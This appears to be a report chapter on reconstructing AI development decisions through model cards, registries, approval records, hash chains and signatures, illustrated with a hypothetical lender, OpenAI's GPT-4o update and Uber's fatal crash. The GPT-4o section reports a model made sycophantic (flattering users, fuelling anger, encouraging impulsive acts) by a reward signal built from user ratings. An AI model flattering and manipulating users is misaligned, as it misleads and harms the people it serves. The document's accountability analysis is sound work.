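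Other audits looked at the documents one by one. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) checked 100 model cards for a list of topics. Technical topics appeared in more than 90% of the cards, but safety-critical topics often appeared in fewer than half. It also compared recent cards from five leading developers and found that OpenAI's card for GPT-5 had the most extensive safety testing and Anthropic's card for Claude 4.5 had the most detailed reporting on the whole system. Like the keyword counts, these percentages measure how many cards cover a topic, not whether the developers reported everything they had found.

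*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) collected about 102,000 published results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. Of the combinations of model, benchmark and scoring method, 96.5% lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test, such as the temperature or the prompt template. When a developer and an outsider had both reported on the same model and benchmark, the outsiders supplied 16.6% of these settings and the developers supplied none.

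Independent checks were also rare, with only one party reporting a result for 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs. When several organisations reported results for the same pair, their scores differed by more than the researchers' 5% threshold in 51.9% of cases. A gap between a published score and an outsider's score is therefore too common to be much evidence of dishonesty. The gap may come from a different prompt, and the evaluation log would record which settings the developer used.

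Reuel and colleagues left pilot tests, testing plans committed to in advance and changes made partway through out of their cards, because developers rarely publish this information and the fields would have stayed empty. It is some of the most valuable material for an investigator. If a team planned ten risk tests and dropped two after a bad pilot, an investigator could start by asking why it dropped those two.

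Documents written after a release can't show what a developer knew before it, so they should be considered separately. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (2025) similarly divides its data into 186 reports that developers issued at release and 248 later reports from developers and outsiders. A later report might still prompt an investigator to ask whether the developer had run the same test before release.

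### What a card can prove

A dated copy of a card is good evidence of what the developer said in public, and when. If the card describes a specific risk, it also shows that the developer knew about that risk by then. If the lender's card of June 8 had contained the 62% figure, the lender could not deny knowing it on June 10. A card can also prove that the developer made a false statement. If the lender had written that version 15 performed equally well at all ages, the investigator could compare that claim with the log entry for May 27.

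A card that omits a risk doesn't prove that the developer was unaware of it. The lender's card contained no results by age. It would have looked the same if nobody had tested for differences by age, if a test had found none, or if a test had found a large one and somebody had decided to leave it out. EvalEval's *Evaluation Cards* tool, which displays the results that Reuel and colleagues gathered, follows the rule that "silence about a safety benchmark is itself information". The rule is correct, but such silence mostly helps investigators decide where to look next.

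An omission from a model card is more suspicious when earlier cards included the missing information. If the lender's cards for versions 12, 13 and 14 had all given approval rates by age and the card for version 15 did not, somebody probably chose to leave them out, and the investigator can ask who and why. The omission would be much weaker evidence if no card had ever included them. The same comparison can work for a frontier developer that publishes several cards a year.

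Developers could fairly reply that this asks too much of a model card. Liang and colleagues describe documentation as a bridge between developers and users, and a user mainly wants to know whether a model suits the job. *AI Transparency Starts With the Audience* (Allison-Hope and Wallace, 2026) asks what companies should publish, for whom, and which decisions the information should support. On that approach, a card for loan officers should be short and practical. Listing every failed run and abandoned checkpoint would make it less useful to them, and for some frontier models, publishing every test result could help people misuse the model.

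The reply is a good defence of short cards, but a company that gives it can't also present its card as a complete account of what it knew. Accountability was one of the original aims of model cards. Samadi (2026), in *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims*, writes that system cards have become part of how frontier laboratories answer to the public for their models, while the evidence that matters most to the release decision may stay inside the company.

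A developer can serve both readers by keeping a second, internal card. *MERCI Cards* (2026) proposes a record for each round of testing in high-stakes fields, whether or not the round ends in a release. The team records the configuration it ran, the scores, the decision that followed, and its reasons for each choice. If the lender had kept such cards, the one for May 27 would have shown the 62% figure next to whatever the team decided to do about it.

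## Finding out who approved the release and why

The lender had the age result on May 27 and put version 15 into service on June 10. The investigator needs to know who approved the release, what they had read and why they went ahead. The model registry is the natural place to look first, because many teams approve models there.

### What two registries record of an approval

In MLflow's open-source registry, an approval is just a tag that anyone with permission can write, as in the loan entry. Approval procedures are more formal in two commercial registries, Databricks' Unity Catalog and Amazon Web Services' (AWS) machine-learning service, SageMaker.

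A team using Unity Catalog can set up a deployment job, a series of steps that starts whenever somebody registers a new version of a model. In the simplest example in Databricks' *MLflow 3 deployment jobs*, the job tests the model, waits for approval and then deploys it. The approver reads the test scores on the version's page and clicks a button, which adds a tag such as "Approval_Check: Approved". Databricks' template code for this step checks only that the tag exists and is set to "approved", so the job also continues if someone sets the tag by hand without looking at the scores.

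The registry's activity log keeps a history of these jobs. The first run always fails at the approval step because nobody has approved the version yet, and an investigator could mistake that failure for a rejection.

Databricks also lets a company require separate approvals from different teams, such as legal and security, and prevent a model's owner from approving it. These controls narrow down who could have approved a release. They don't help much in finding out why someone approved it, because the approval procedure, which Databricks calls experimental, has no field for a reason.

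According to AWS's *UpdateModelPackage*, a model version in SageMaker can have the status "PendingManualApproval", "Approved" or "Rejected", and the approver can add a description of up to 1,024 characters, or roughly 170 words, but AWS doesn't require one.

The approval may have been automatic. AWS's *Update the Approval Status of a Model* explains that code can set a model's status based on a test result, and that changing the status to "Approved" can start deployment automatically. If the lender's code approved every model with an accuracy above 85%, nobody chose to release version 15 in particular. The investigator would need to find out who chose the 85% threshold and who left loan approval rates by age out of the rule.

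Later changes can also hide an approval. AWS's *DescribeModelPackage* lists what SageMaker returns when someone looks up a version, including its current status, one approval description, and the time and author of the last modification. The list does not include earlier approvals. Suppose the lender had used SageMaker, approved version 15 on June 10, and changed it to "Rejected" on June 12 because it ran too slowly. In October, the investigator would see a rejected model and might conclude that the lender had never approved it. AWS's separate activity log, CloudTrail, could show the June 10 approval if the lender had kept the log.

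| | Unity Catalog | SageMaker |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | A tag that reads "Approved" | One of three statuses |
| Account | The version's creator and last updater | The version's creator and last modifier |
| Time | Creation, last update and a history of deployment jobs | Creation and last modification |
| Reason | No field in the approval procedure | An optional description |

The account in either record may not belong to the approver. Databricks records who last updated a version, and that person may only have corrected a typing error. In SageMaker, the person changing a version's stage works under an execution role, a set of permissions that several people may share, as AWS's *Update a model package stage and status example (boto3)* describes. If a dozen engineers can use the role, an investigator who has only its name has a dozen people to interview.

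An older Databricks registry is better in some respects. Databricks' *List transition requests* describes separate entries for requests to move a model into production and for the approval, rejection or cancellation of those requests. Each entry has a user, a time and an optional comment of up to 65,535 characters, so the registry could record an objection as a rejected request with an explanation. But users with permission can edit or delete the comments, and the documentation's sample comment, "This version is great!", doesn't explain why a model was approved. *Workspace Model Registry example* warns that Databricks will deprecate this registry.

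Other products show that registries could hold more. C3 AI's *Approve Models in the Model Registry* describes an approval record to which users can attach files as supporting evidence. AWS's *Update audit (governance) information (Studio)* describes a SageMaker audit page for a model's owners, intended use and risks. That page would help the investigator find people to interview, but the list of owners wouldn't show why someone approved the release.

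### What the approval leaves out

Suppose the registry shows that Okafor approved version 15 at 4:10 p.m. on June 10, and the investigator learns the rest from interviews. The lender was starting an advertising campaign on June 12 and wanted the new model in place. The analyst who ran the age test had asked for two more weeks to look into the result. The team had discussed keeping version 14, or having loan officers review every refusal of an applicant over sixty, and decided against both. A manager had waived the lender's rule that group differences above ten percentage points needed an explanation. Okafor knew about the waiver but not the analyst's request, and approved the model because it was more accurate than version 14.

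The registry entry would have been the same if nobody had objected, the team had followed every rule and there had been no deadline. Yet these details determine who is responsible for what. The waiver points to the manager, the analyst's request shows that someone inside the company had seen a problem, and the rejected alternatives show that the lender could have avoided the harm without abandoning the model.

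Ojewale and colleagues want approvals and waivers recorded separately, with their reasons and scope, alongside the technical events. They also want a project's records to identify the team that started the project and the person or role that owns the system in production. In the lender's case, the waiver would then have had its own recorded author and date.

### OpenAI's sycophantic update to GPT-4o

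OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, made the model flatter users, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and encourage impulsive actions. OpenAI calls this behaviour sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company made the update and why it went ahead with the launch. Few companies have published both explanations for a release like this, so the case is a good test of how much the four routine records would have captured.

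OpenAI builds these updates by testing many small changes separately and then combining them. During reinforcement learning, it scores each answer using several reward signals with different weights. The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

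An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose the main signal scores an honest answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while the user-feedback signal scores them 0.3 and 0.8. If the user-feedback score is added to the main score with a weight of 0.2, the honest answer wins by 0.86 to 0.76. If the weight is raised to 0.5 and the scores stay the same, the flattering answer wins by 1.00 to 0.95.

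Before the launch, OpenAI's offline tests, which use fixed sets of questions, generally looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new model. None of the launch tests specifically tracked sycophancy. OpenAI researchers were working on related problems, such as emotional reliance on chatbots, but their work was not yet part of the launch process.

OpenAI also has experienced staff talk to each new model at length. Some of them reported that this one "felt" slightly off. People at the company had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while, but these staff didn't explicitly flag it, and some were more concerned about a change in tone and style.

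OpenAI says it had to decide whether to hold back the update because of the testers' impressions alone, despite favourable measurements. It launched the update because users in the trial had responded well, and later called that decision "the wrong call". The rollout began on April 24 and finished the next day. On the night of Sunday, April 27, the company changed the system prompt to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the earlier model, which took about 24 hours.

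The table breaks the explanation into separate facts and marks which of the four kinds of record would normally contain each one. The markings are inferred from what those records usually contain, because OpenAI's internal files are not public.

| Fact in OpenAI's explanation | Experiment log | Dataset version | Model registry | Model card |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The update added a reward signal from user ratings | Yes | Yes, for the ratings | Through the link to the run | Seldom |
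| The combined changes may have weakened the main signal | The weights, but not their effect | No | No | No |
| Offline tests generally looked good | Yes | No | Sometimes | Yes |
| Users in a small trial liked the model | Seldom | No | Seldom | Seldom |
| No launch test tracked sycophancy | Only as a gap in the list of tests | No | No | Only as a gap |
| Some expert testers felt that something was off | No | No | Only in an optional comment | No |
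| OpenAI launched the update | No | No | Yes, as a change of status | Sometimes, as a date |
| It did so because users in the trial had liked the model | No | No | Only in an optional comment | No |

The last column is too favorable. OpenAI publishes system cards for major launches, but it expected this update to be subtle and didn't announce it in advance. It later admitted that its release notes had included too little information.

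With only the four records, an investigator could probably have worked out what changed in training and seen that the test scores were good. A routine record would have included the testers' unease only if somebody had typed it into an optional field. Without it, the investigator would naturally have concluded that OpenAI had no warning.

How much the testers' misgivings count against the decision to release depends on how often they had raised similar concerns before, which OpenAI doesn't report. If they had misgivings about four updates out of five, and those updates turned out fine, then going ahead was reasonable, even though it turned out badly. If they had rarely raised concerns, the decision is much harder to defend. The investigator would need the testers' comments on earlier updates, including updates that caused no trouble.

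In its explanation, OpenAI also doesn't identify the person or committee with the final say, and writes only that "we" made the choice. It doesn't mention a deadline, or whether anyone suggested a longer trial as an alternative to launching or holding back. The explanation is more believable because OpenAI admits a mistake, which is against its interest, but it is still the company's own account.

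The company's first public explanation was narrower. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), a post on OpenAI's community forum, quotes the company as saying it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". Willison (2025), in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, called that account "relatively thin" and welcomed the longer one, comparing it to a good report on a service outage. The longer account appeared on May 2, about a week after the launch, when the people involved could still remember their reasoning, which an investigator arriving six months later can't count on.

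OpenAI promised to explicitly approve a model's behaviour before each launch, weighing testers' impressions as well as measurements, and to block launches over behaviour problems even when user trials look good. This would help by creating a definite moment of approval. But OpenAI did not promise to record who gives the approval or how they resolve a disagreement between the testers and the scores. A company could meet the same commitment with an approval step that records neither.

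### What investigators learned about Uber's test vehicle from data and from people

An earlier case shows what a well-resourced investigator can do when the technical data are excellent. On March 18, 2018, a test vehicle struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The vehicle was a Volvo that Uber's Advanced Technologies Group (ATG) had fitted with an automated driving system still in development. An operator sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency.

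The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents, spent 20 months on the case. Its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), combines the vehicle's data with interviews, company statements and internal documents.

| Subject | From the vehicle's data and video | From interviews, statements and company documents |
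|---|---|---|
| Detection | The system detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, then switched between classifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object | Operators routinely met people crossing away from crosswalks, and ATG trained them for it |
| Braking | The system suppressed braking for one second, starting 1.2 seconds before impact | ATG feared that false alarms would cause needless extreme manoeuvres |
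| Volvo's own emergency braking | It was off | Volvo and ATG considered the two systems incompatible |
| The operator | She looked down for 34% of the time that the car was moving on public roads | ATG had gone from two operators per car to one, which let it run more cars |
| Supervision | A camera had recorded her throughout | Managers seldom checked such video, and ATG had no formal safety plan |

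The middle column reconstructs the crash almost to the hundredth of a second, and the NTSB could identify the exact software version. But none of this explains why the car didn't brake hard after detecting someone in the road. Investigators needed ATG to explain the design, and they needed company records to understand why nobody was sitting beside the operator who might have noticed her looking away.

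Investigators also needed the data to check the interviews. The operator told them that her personal phone had been in her bag and that she had been attending to the car's tablet, which she used to record unusual events. The tablet's log showed no interaction during the last 19 minutes of the drive, and records from a video service showed that her account had been streaming a television programme for the whole trip. If investigators had relied on her recollection, they would have blamed the tablet's design.

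The clearest gap concerns the alternatives ATG considered. Volvo and ATG said that the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and could interfere with each other, and that the brakes couldn't prioritize between conflicting commands. After the crash, ATG changed its radar frequency and kept Volvo's system on. In simulations that assumed ideal sensors, Volvo found that its system would have avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations of the woman's movements and cut the impact speed to below 10 miles per hour in the other three. A dated record of the original decision to turn Volvo's system off could have shown whether ATG had considered changing the frequency before the crash and, if so, why it hadn't.

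Sometimes missing records were informative. ATG told the NTSB that managers spot-checked operators' videos, but it couldn't document how often because it kept records only of checks that found a violation. In under a year, ATG had identified 18 operators who broke the phone policy, and there was no evidence that anyone had reviewed this operator's videos before the crash.

The comparison with AI models has limits. The NTSB could interview the people involved and obtain documents from a cooperating company, while someone refused a loan can usually do neither. The NTSB also doesn't assign fault or legal liability, so it attributes most of these decisions to ATG as a whole. It explains why the car behaved as it did much better than it identifies which managers should answer for it.

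### The problem of many hands

The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause, but no one person's action is enough to explain the death. The contributing factors it listed were ATG's weak risk assessment, its poor supervision of operators, its failure to address their growing complacency, the woman's decision to cross there, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

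When many officials contribute to a decision, it may be hard to find any one of them who is responsible for the result. The political theorist Dennis Thompson gave this difficulty its usual name, the problem of many hands, in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials: The Problem of Many Hands* (1980). He criticised two common solutions. Blaming whoever is at the top is simple, but that person may have known nothing about the matter. Blaming everyone leaves nobody in particular accountable. Thompson preferred to ask what each person contributed, what they knew and whether they were free to act differently.

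In *Accountability in a Computerized Society* (1996), Helen Nissenbaum applied to computing the problem of "many hands", the difficulty of assigning responsibility when many people contribute to an outcome. She listed it among four barriers to holding people accountable for harm. Modern AI involves even more people, because different organisations supply the base model, the data, the fine-tuning and the finished service. Ojewale and colleagues argue that it is hard to assign responsibility across these organisations without a shared, dated record of changes and approvals.

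In the lender's case, the supplier could say nobody had told it what its file was for. The engineer trained the model on the data provided, the analyst reported the age result, and the manager waived a rule that others had often waived. Okafor approved a model that had apparently passed its checks. All of this could be true, and the lender would still have released a model that turned away people who would have repaid.

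A registry can make this worse by recording only the final approver. Okafor's name is the easiest to find, so a hurried investigator may treat Okafor as the decision-maker. Answering Thompson's questions requires a record for each contributor: what the analyst reported and to whom, what the manager knew when granting the waiver, and whether Okafor had the authority to delay a launch that the marketing department had already announced.

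### The internal audit file

Raji, Smart and colleagues (2020), in *Closing the AI Accountability Gap*, proposed that companies build such a record before a release instead of leaving it to an outsider afterwards. An internal audit team, separate from the engineers who build the system, works through five stages and collects documents at each:

1. **Scoping.** The auditors examine the system's purpose and intended use, and compare them with the company's stated principles and the possible effects on society.
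2. **Mapping.** They identify the people involved in building the system and those it affects, interview staff, and start a list of ways in which it could fail.
3. **Artifact collection.** They gather the existing documents, including model cards and descriptions of the datasets, and check for missing ones.
4. **Testing.** They try to make the system fail and rank the risks by likelihood and severity.
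5. **Reflection.** They compare the results with the principles from the first stage, agree with the product team on how to reduce the risks, and write a final report.

The file that holds all this is modelled on the design history file that US medical-device makers keep to show how they developed a product. The interviews, the ranked risks and the plan for reducing them are the most valuable parts for the investigator, because the four routine records contain little of this. If the lender's auditors had asked how the supplier defined a default, they might have caught the late pension payments before training began. Even if they had missed the error, the investigator would have known which meeting to ask about from a ranked risk of "lower approval rates for older applicants" with no action beside it.

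The audit team works for the company it audits, and Raji and colleagues acknowledge that it may share the company's biases. Regulators make a related demand in their guidance to banks, which calls for independent challenge of the banks' models. If executives read the audit report and release the model anyway, the audit file won't by itself explain why. Somebody has to add the executives' decision and reasons to the file, and a registry such as C3 AI's could then link the approval to it.

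### Whether legal exposure makes recorded reasons less candid

A lawyer might advise the lender against all of this. If Okafor writes down a doubt about version 15 and the model later harms someone, a claimant can present that doubt as proof that the lender knew of the risk. People who expect this may write less, or write the same safe phrase every time. The registry would then have a reason for every release, but those reasons wouldn't help anyone find out why the lender approved it.

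Regulators and lawmakers have acted on this worry in aviation and medicine. In the United States, pilots and air traffic controllers can report their own mistakes confidentially to a programme run by NASA, and the aviation regulator usually doesn't penalise people for unintentional violations that they report promptly. Many US states also limit the use of hospitals' internal error reviews in lawsuits. These protections show that lawmakers and regulators expect fear to keep people quiet, but don't show how much information people withhold because of it.

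The Uber inquiry gives mixed evidence on whether fear of consequences keeps people from being candid. ATG encouraged operators to report their own violations and each other's, but it could dismiss them for using a phone at the wheel, and no colleague ever reported the operator in the Tempe crash. Her account of the drive didn't match the records. But ATG told the NTSB why it had suppressed braking and acknowledged that its video checks were infrequent, although both statements reflected badly on the company. One case can't show how much fear of consequences shaped either account.

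These examples of accident reporting are a poor guide to how much candour a company would lose by asking approvers for reasons. Pilots, doctors and Uber's staff were describing something that had already gone wrong, whereas Okafor would be explaining a choice that still seemed sensible. Someone who believes in a decision has less to hide, and a good reason written at the time can help the company in court.

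Leaving the reasons out of the registry also wouldn't keep them out of court, because the other side in a lawsuit can often obtain internal messages. The lender might then have to defend its decision with offhand chat messages instead of a considered explanation. Attorney-client privilege protects some conversations with lawyers, but a company can't run every release through its lawyers just to keep the reasons secret.

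US law deals with the problem in transport by separating the analysis from the facts. No one can use any part of an NTSB accident report in a lawsuit for damages arising from the accident, but that rule doesn't make Uber's own records secret. A company could make the same distinction by keeping a factual record of each approval and seeking legal protection only for the frank review it carries out after something goes wrong.

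An approver asked "Why did you approve this model?" can easily answer "It met our requirements." If the questions on the form are instead which test results Okafor read, which rules anyone waived and who disagreed, it is harder to answer vaguely, and the investigator can check the answers against the evaluation log, the waiver and the analyst's messages. Some people would probably raise their objections by telephone instead, and no form can prevent that. But if forty approvals in a row contain the same sentence, the investigator at least knows to disregard it and interview the people who signed.

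## Checking that the records are complete and unaltered

The case against the lender rests on a log entry for the May 27 age test, a waiver, a June 10 approval and the training records for version 15. The lender has held all of them for months when the regulator asks its question in October. Before relying on them, the investigator needs to know who could have changed them during that time and whether a change would have left a trace.

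### What staff can change in common tracking tools

MLflow's login is optional, and until a company turns it on, anyone who can reach the server can change what is stored there. MLflow's *Authentication with Username and Password* lists what users can do once login is on. New users can only read. A user with "EDIT" permission can also change a run's tags, move an alias and rewrite a version's description. Deleting a run or a version requires "MANAGE" permission, which MLflow automatically gives to whoever created the experiment or the registered model. The engineer who set up the loan-scoring project could therefore delete parts of its history.

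Anyone with permission to log a new result can also change or delete a run's tags, so a company can't use these settings to let engineers add to a run's record without letting them revise it. Release 3.17, the second-newest that MLflow lists, added finer controls. According to MLflow's *Role-Based Access Control (RBAC)*, a company can now make runs read-only for some staff while letting them edit the experiment that contains the runs. However, no rule can restrict a workspace's administrators. An administrator of the whole server can also turn off the login system by restarting the server, so the investigator should ask for the server's start-up history as well as its list of users.

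Some deleted records can be restored. The blogger claudia explains that deleting an MLflow run only marks it as deleted in the database, and that someone can restore it later. But MLflow's *Model Registry Workflows* warns that deleting a registered model or one of its versions is "irrevocable". Databricks keeps deleted runs for 30 days on its hosted service, so if someone at the lender deleted the May runs there on August 1, the runs would be gone by the end of the month.

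Some tools record who made a change. Weights & Biases (W&B), a commercial tracking service, keeps an audit log of users' actions. W&B's *Track user activity with audit logs* lists fields for the action, the user's email address, the IP address and the time, but none for the old and new values. The investigator might learn that an engineer updated the May 27 run on August 3, but not whether the engineer corrected a typo or changed 62% to 72%. On W&B's shared cloud service, only customers on the Enterprise plan can get these logs.

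MLflow's *Webhooks* describes an experimental feature that sends a message to an outside address when somebody sets a tag or an alias on a model version. If the lender had sent these messages to its auditor, the auditor would have a dated record of "production" moving to version 15 on June 10 and back to version 14 two days later. The list of events that trigger a message doesn't include deleting a run or a version, or rewriting a description. The sample messages don't include a user's name, and MLflow's source code shows that the message about a deleted tag includes the tag's name but not its former value.

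### How a hash chain exposes a changed entry

A hash chain makes later edits detectable. Each record includes the hash of the record before it, and the software computes the record's own hash from both that hash and the record's text. The example below uses invented four-character hashes to keep it readable.

| Record | Text | Previous code | This record's code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | May 27: version 15 approves 62% of applicants over sixty | 0000 | 7c1e |
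| 2 | June 9: manager waives the ten-point rule | 7c1e | b240 |
| 3 | June 10: Okafor approves version 15 | b240 | 93fa |

On June 10, the lender emails the last code, 93fa, to its auditor. In August, somebody at the lender decides to improve the age result:

1. They change 62% to 72% in record 1. Its code becomes 5d08, but record 2 still contains 7c1e, so anyone who checks the chain will see the mismatch.
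2. They put 5d08 into record 2. This changes record 2, whose own code becomes e61b, and now record 3 doesn't match.
3. They put e61b into record 3, whose code becomes 2f77.

The three records agree again, and the lender's copy contains no sign of the edit. But the auditor still has 93fa, and the altered chain ends in 2f77. To escape detection, the forger would need altered records whose chain also ended in 93fa. Producing them would be easy with these four-character codes, but not with the full-length hashes that real systems use.

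The outside copy also reveals a deletion. If the forger removed record 3, the remaining two would still form a valid chain, but it would end in b240 instead of the code the auditor holds. The auditor's code can't show which record changed unless the auditor has the records too. The code protects only the records that were in the chain when the lender sent it. A company that sends a code once a month can rewrite any record added since the last code without being detected.

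For large collections of records, software often builds a tree of hashes, combining them in pairs until one remains at the top. Anyone can then confirm that a record belongs to a tree of a million records by checking about 20 hashes. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (Nirujan, Paudel and Ginde, 2026) describes a system called HvCoSS that links datasets, preprocessing scripts, settings and weights in a similar structure. It writes the top hash to a ledger that several parties share, so if any of the files changes, the recomputed top hash no longer matches the one in the ledger.

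An investigator can also hash the evidence on receiving it. Dehghantanha and Homayoun recommend this, along with a log of everyone who handles the evidence afterwards. If the regulator hashes the evidence in October, it can show that its own copy hasn't changed since then, but not what the lender did with the original between June and October.

### What a signature on a model establishes

Unlike a hash chain, a digital signature can show who wrote a record, because the signer computes it with a private key that only the signer should have. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. Three open-source projects apply signatures to software and, increasingly, to models.

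Sigstore ties a signature to a login, such as a company email address or an automated workflow, and enters it in a public log that nobody can alter without detection. In 2025, the Open Source Security Foundation released a tool that uses Sigstore to sign models. It hashes every file in the model's folder, lists the hashes and signs the list. If the lender had signed version 15 this way on June 9, the public log would help prove that those exact weights existed before the release.

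SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is a set of requirements for recording how software was built. Its central record is a build attestation, a signed statement of which code and inputs went into a build and which file it produced. A team can treat a training run as a build. At SLSA's second level, the platform that ran the build signs the statement. At the third, the platform also prevents the code it runs from accessing the signing key, so the engineer's script can't forge the statement.

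The third project, in-toto, covers a whole sequence of steps. The owner of the process signs a plan listing the steps and who may perform each. Whoever performs a step signs a record of the input and output files and their hashes, and a program then checks that the output of one step is the input of the next. If someone at the lender had deleted rows from the application file between cleaning and training, the hashes would not match.

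The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) sets a standard for signed labels on photographs and video, and has extended it to models. C2PA's *Guidance for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* describes a signed manifest containing hashes of a model's files and its training data. The manifest for a fine-tuned model lists the base model and the fine-tuning data as ingredients, and each checkpoint can have a manifest that names the previous checkpoint. A manifest for version 15 would have shown exactly which "roberta-base" the lender's engineers had downloaded.

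| Signature | Usual signer | What it establishes about version 15 |
|---|---|---|
| On the model's files | The lender | These are the exact weights the lender signed |
| On an in-toto step | The person or program that did the step | The signer stated that these files went in and those came out |
| On a SLSA build attestation | The training platform | The platform stated which code and inputs produced the weights |
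| On a C2PA manifest | Whoever assembled the manifest | The signer linked the weights to these data files and checkpoints |

A statement generated by the platform is usually better evidence than one written by an engineer, who may be influenced by a deadline or the prospect of promotion. This advantage is smaller if the lender runs the platform and its administrators can access the signing key.

### Why an unaltered record may be false or incomplete

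A set of records is reliable only if every record was true when entered, none has been altered since signing, and none is missing. Cryptography protects only against alteration. Signing software works on the bytes of a file, so it produces a valid signature whether the statement in the file is true or false.

For example, the supplier could have signed its repayment file in May, and the lender could have checked the signature before training and kept the file unchanged until October. Every check would pass, but the file would still contain the 200 false defaults. C2PA's guidance is somewhat too optimistic in describing a model trained on protected data and software as ready to make "secure predictions", because the protection detects tampering after the signature but not errors that were already in the data.

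A C2PA manifest can include an attestation about the device and software that created the model, which makes it harder for an engineer to record a training run that never happened. But the investigator has to trust the device's maker, and the attestation doesn't cover facts about the outside world, such as whether a borrower repaid a loan.

Signatures are even less help in detecting missing records. If the analyst had run the age test on a laptop and never logged it, the lender's hash chain would still be valid. A company could deliberately keep unfavorable results out of its records by running tests outside the logged system. Dehghantanha and Homayoun count logging practices that suppress useful traces among the ways an adversary could frustrate an investigation.

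### Testing for false and missing entries

To test whether an entry is true, the investigator needs evidence that doesn't depend on the person who made it. For the May 27 result, the best check is to score the same test cases with the saved weights. If the log gives 72% and the rerun gives 62%, either the entry is wrong or the test cases differ. Dates need checking too, because MLflow lets a script supply a run's start time. The investigator can compare that time with the storage provider's record of when the files arrived, or with engineers' messages about the result.

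Several checks can reveal missing records, though each can also raise a false alarm:

| Check | Suspicious result | Possible innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Version numbers | The registry goes from 9 to 11 | Somebody moved the models from another registry |
| Computing bills | Far more training time than the logged runs used | Idle machines or runs that crashed early |
| Copies held by others | The auditor has a run that the lender doesn't | A routine clean-up |
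| Run identifiers in messages | An engineer mentions a run that isn't in the log | A typing error |

A gap in version numbers is the easiest sign of a missing record to spot, but it can have an innocent cause. For example, MLflow's instructions for moving models to Databricks' newer registry include a script that preserves the original numbering. If a number is missing in the old registry, the script creates an empty version in the new one and immediately deletes it. A gap is therefore a reason to ask what happened. An unbroken sequence is only weak evidence that nothing was deleted, because deleting the newest version leaves no gap until the team registers another. Checking for gaps doesn't work for MLflow's runs, because their identifiers are random.

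Computing bills are more useful for checking the log of runs because the cloud provider produces them, and the lender's engineers can't edit the provider's copy. Suppose the provider billed the lender's training account for 420 chip-hours in May, but the logged runs add up to 310. The log is missing 110 chip-hours, or 26% of the hours billed. Some unlogged time is normal, so the investigator should compare May with other months. If the usual share is 8%, May has about 76 unlogged chip-hours more than usual, enough for 15 runs of five chip-hours each. The provider's list of jobs could show when those hours were used and from which account. A company that uses its own machines has no such bill, but the software that assigns jobs to them usually keeps a similar list.

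The tools differ in what they reveal about deleted runs. Databricks' *Restore Run* documents the same error for a run that never existed and one that was permanently deleted. In W&B, users cannot reuse a deleted run's identifier, according to W&B's *Delete runs*. If an old message mentions an identifier that is missing from the log, an investigator could try to create a run with it. An error would suggest that the run once existed. A successful attempt would add a new run to the evidence, so the investigator should first copy the project and document the test.

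The timing of a deletion can also help show why it was made. Databricks' *Delete Runs* describes a command that bulk-deletes runs created up to a chosen time. A team that uses it every quarter is probably saving space, but one that first uses it in the week after a complaint needs to explain why, possibly to a court that can penalise the destruction of evidence.

Copies held by other people are the most convincing evidence, provided they date from before the dispute. They include the auditor's hashes, the supplier's record of which file the lender downloaded, and earlier exports that the lender sent to a customer. To falsify this evidence, the lender would have to persuade several organisations to change their records in the same way.

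### Proving that a model came from stated data and training

*Proof-of-Learning: Definitions and Practice* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021) proposes a way for developers to prove that the training they describe produced their model. The developer saves checkpoints throughout training, together with the settings and the order of the examples. A verifier picks some of the intervals between checkpoints, repeats the training steps in each and checks that the result is close to the next checkpoint, since rounding differences can prevent an exact match. The researchers hoped that faking such a record would take at least as much work as training the model.

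In 2022, Zhang and colleagues showed in *"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning* that a cheat could construct a record that passed the check using less computation than training required. A year later, Fang, Jia and colleagues, including several of the original scheme's designers, reported in *Proof-of-Learning Is Currently More Broken Than You Think* that forgeries requiring even less computation worked under a range of verification settings. Broadly, the forgeries exploited the tolerance for small differences and the verifier's predictable choice of intervals. Fang and colleagues concluded that a provably secure version would require a better theoretical understanding of how training works.

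*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) introduces proof-of-training-data, which is meant to convince a verifier of which data produced a set of weights. The developer commits in advance to the random seed, so it can't pick a convenient one later. The verifier also tests the checkpoints, because a model briefly predicts examples better after training on them. If the developer claims to have used the officers' notes just before the fortieth checkpoint, that checkpoint should predict those notes unusually well. In the experiments, the combined checks caught every attack then known from the proof-of-learning research.

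A small addition to the data is harder to catch. If a developer hides extra examples in one of 1,000 training intervals and the verifier repeats 20 chosen at random, there is a 2% chance that the altered interval is among them. The verifier also needs the data, code and checkpoints, which the developer may refuse to hand over.

Two later papers address the tolerance for small differences and the need to keep training data secret. In *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024) recorded rounding decisions during training so that a different type of chip could reproduce the weights exactly. A forger therefore can't exploit small differences between the original and reproduced weights, but the largest model they tested had only 117 million weights. In *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks*, Abbaszadeh and colleagues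 (2024) presented a method that lets a developer prove it followed the training procedure without revealing the data. For a model with 10 million weights, each training step took about 15 minutes to prove. At that rate, proving a run of 10,000 steps would take about 104 days.

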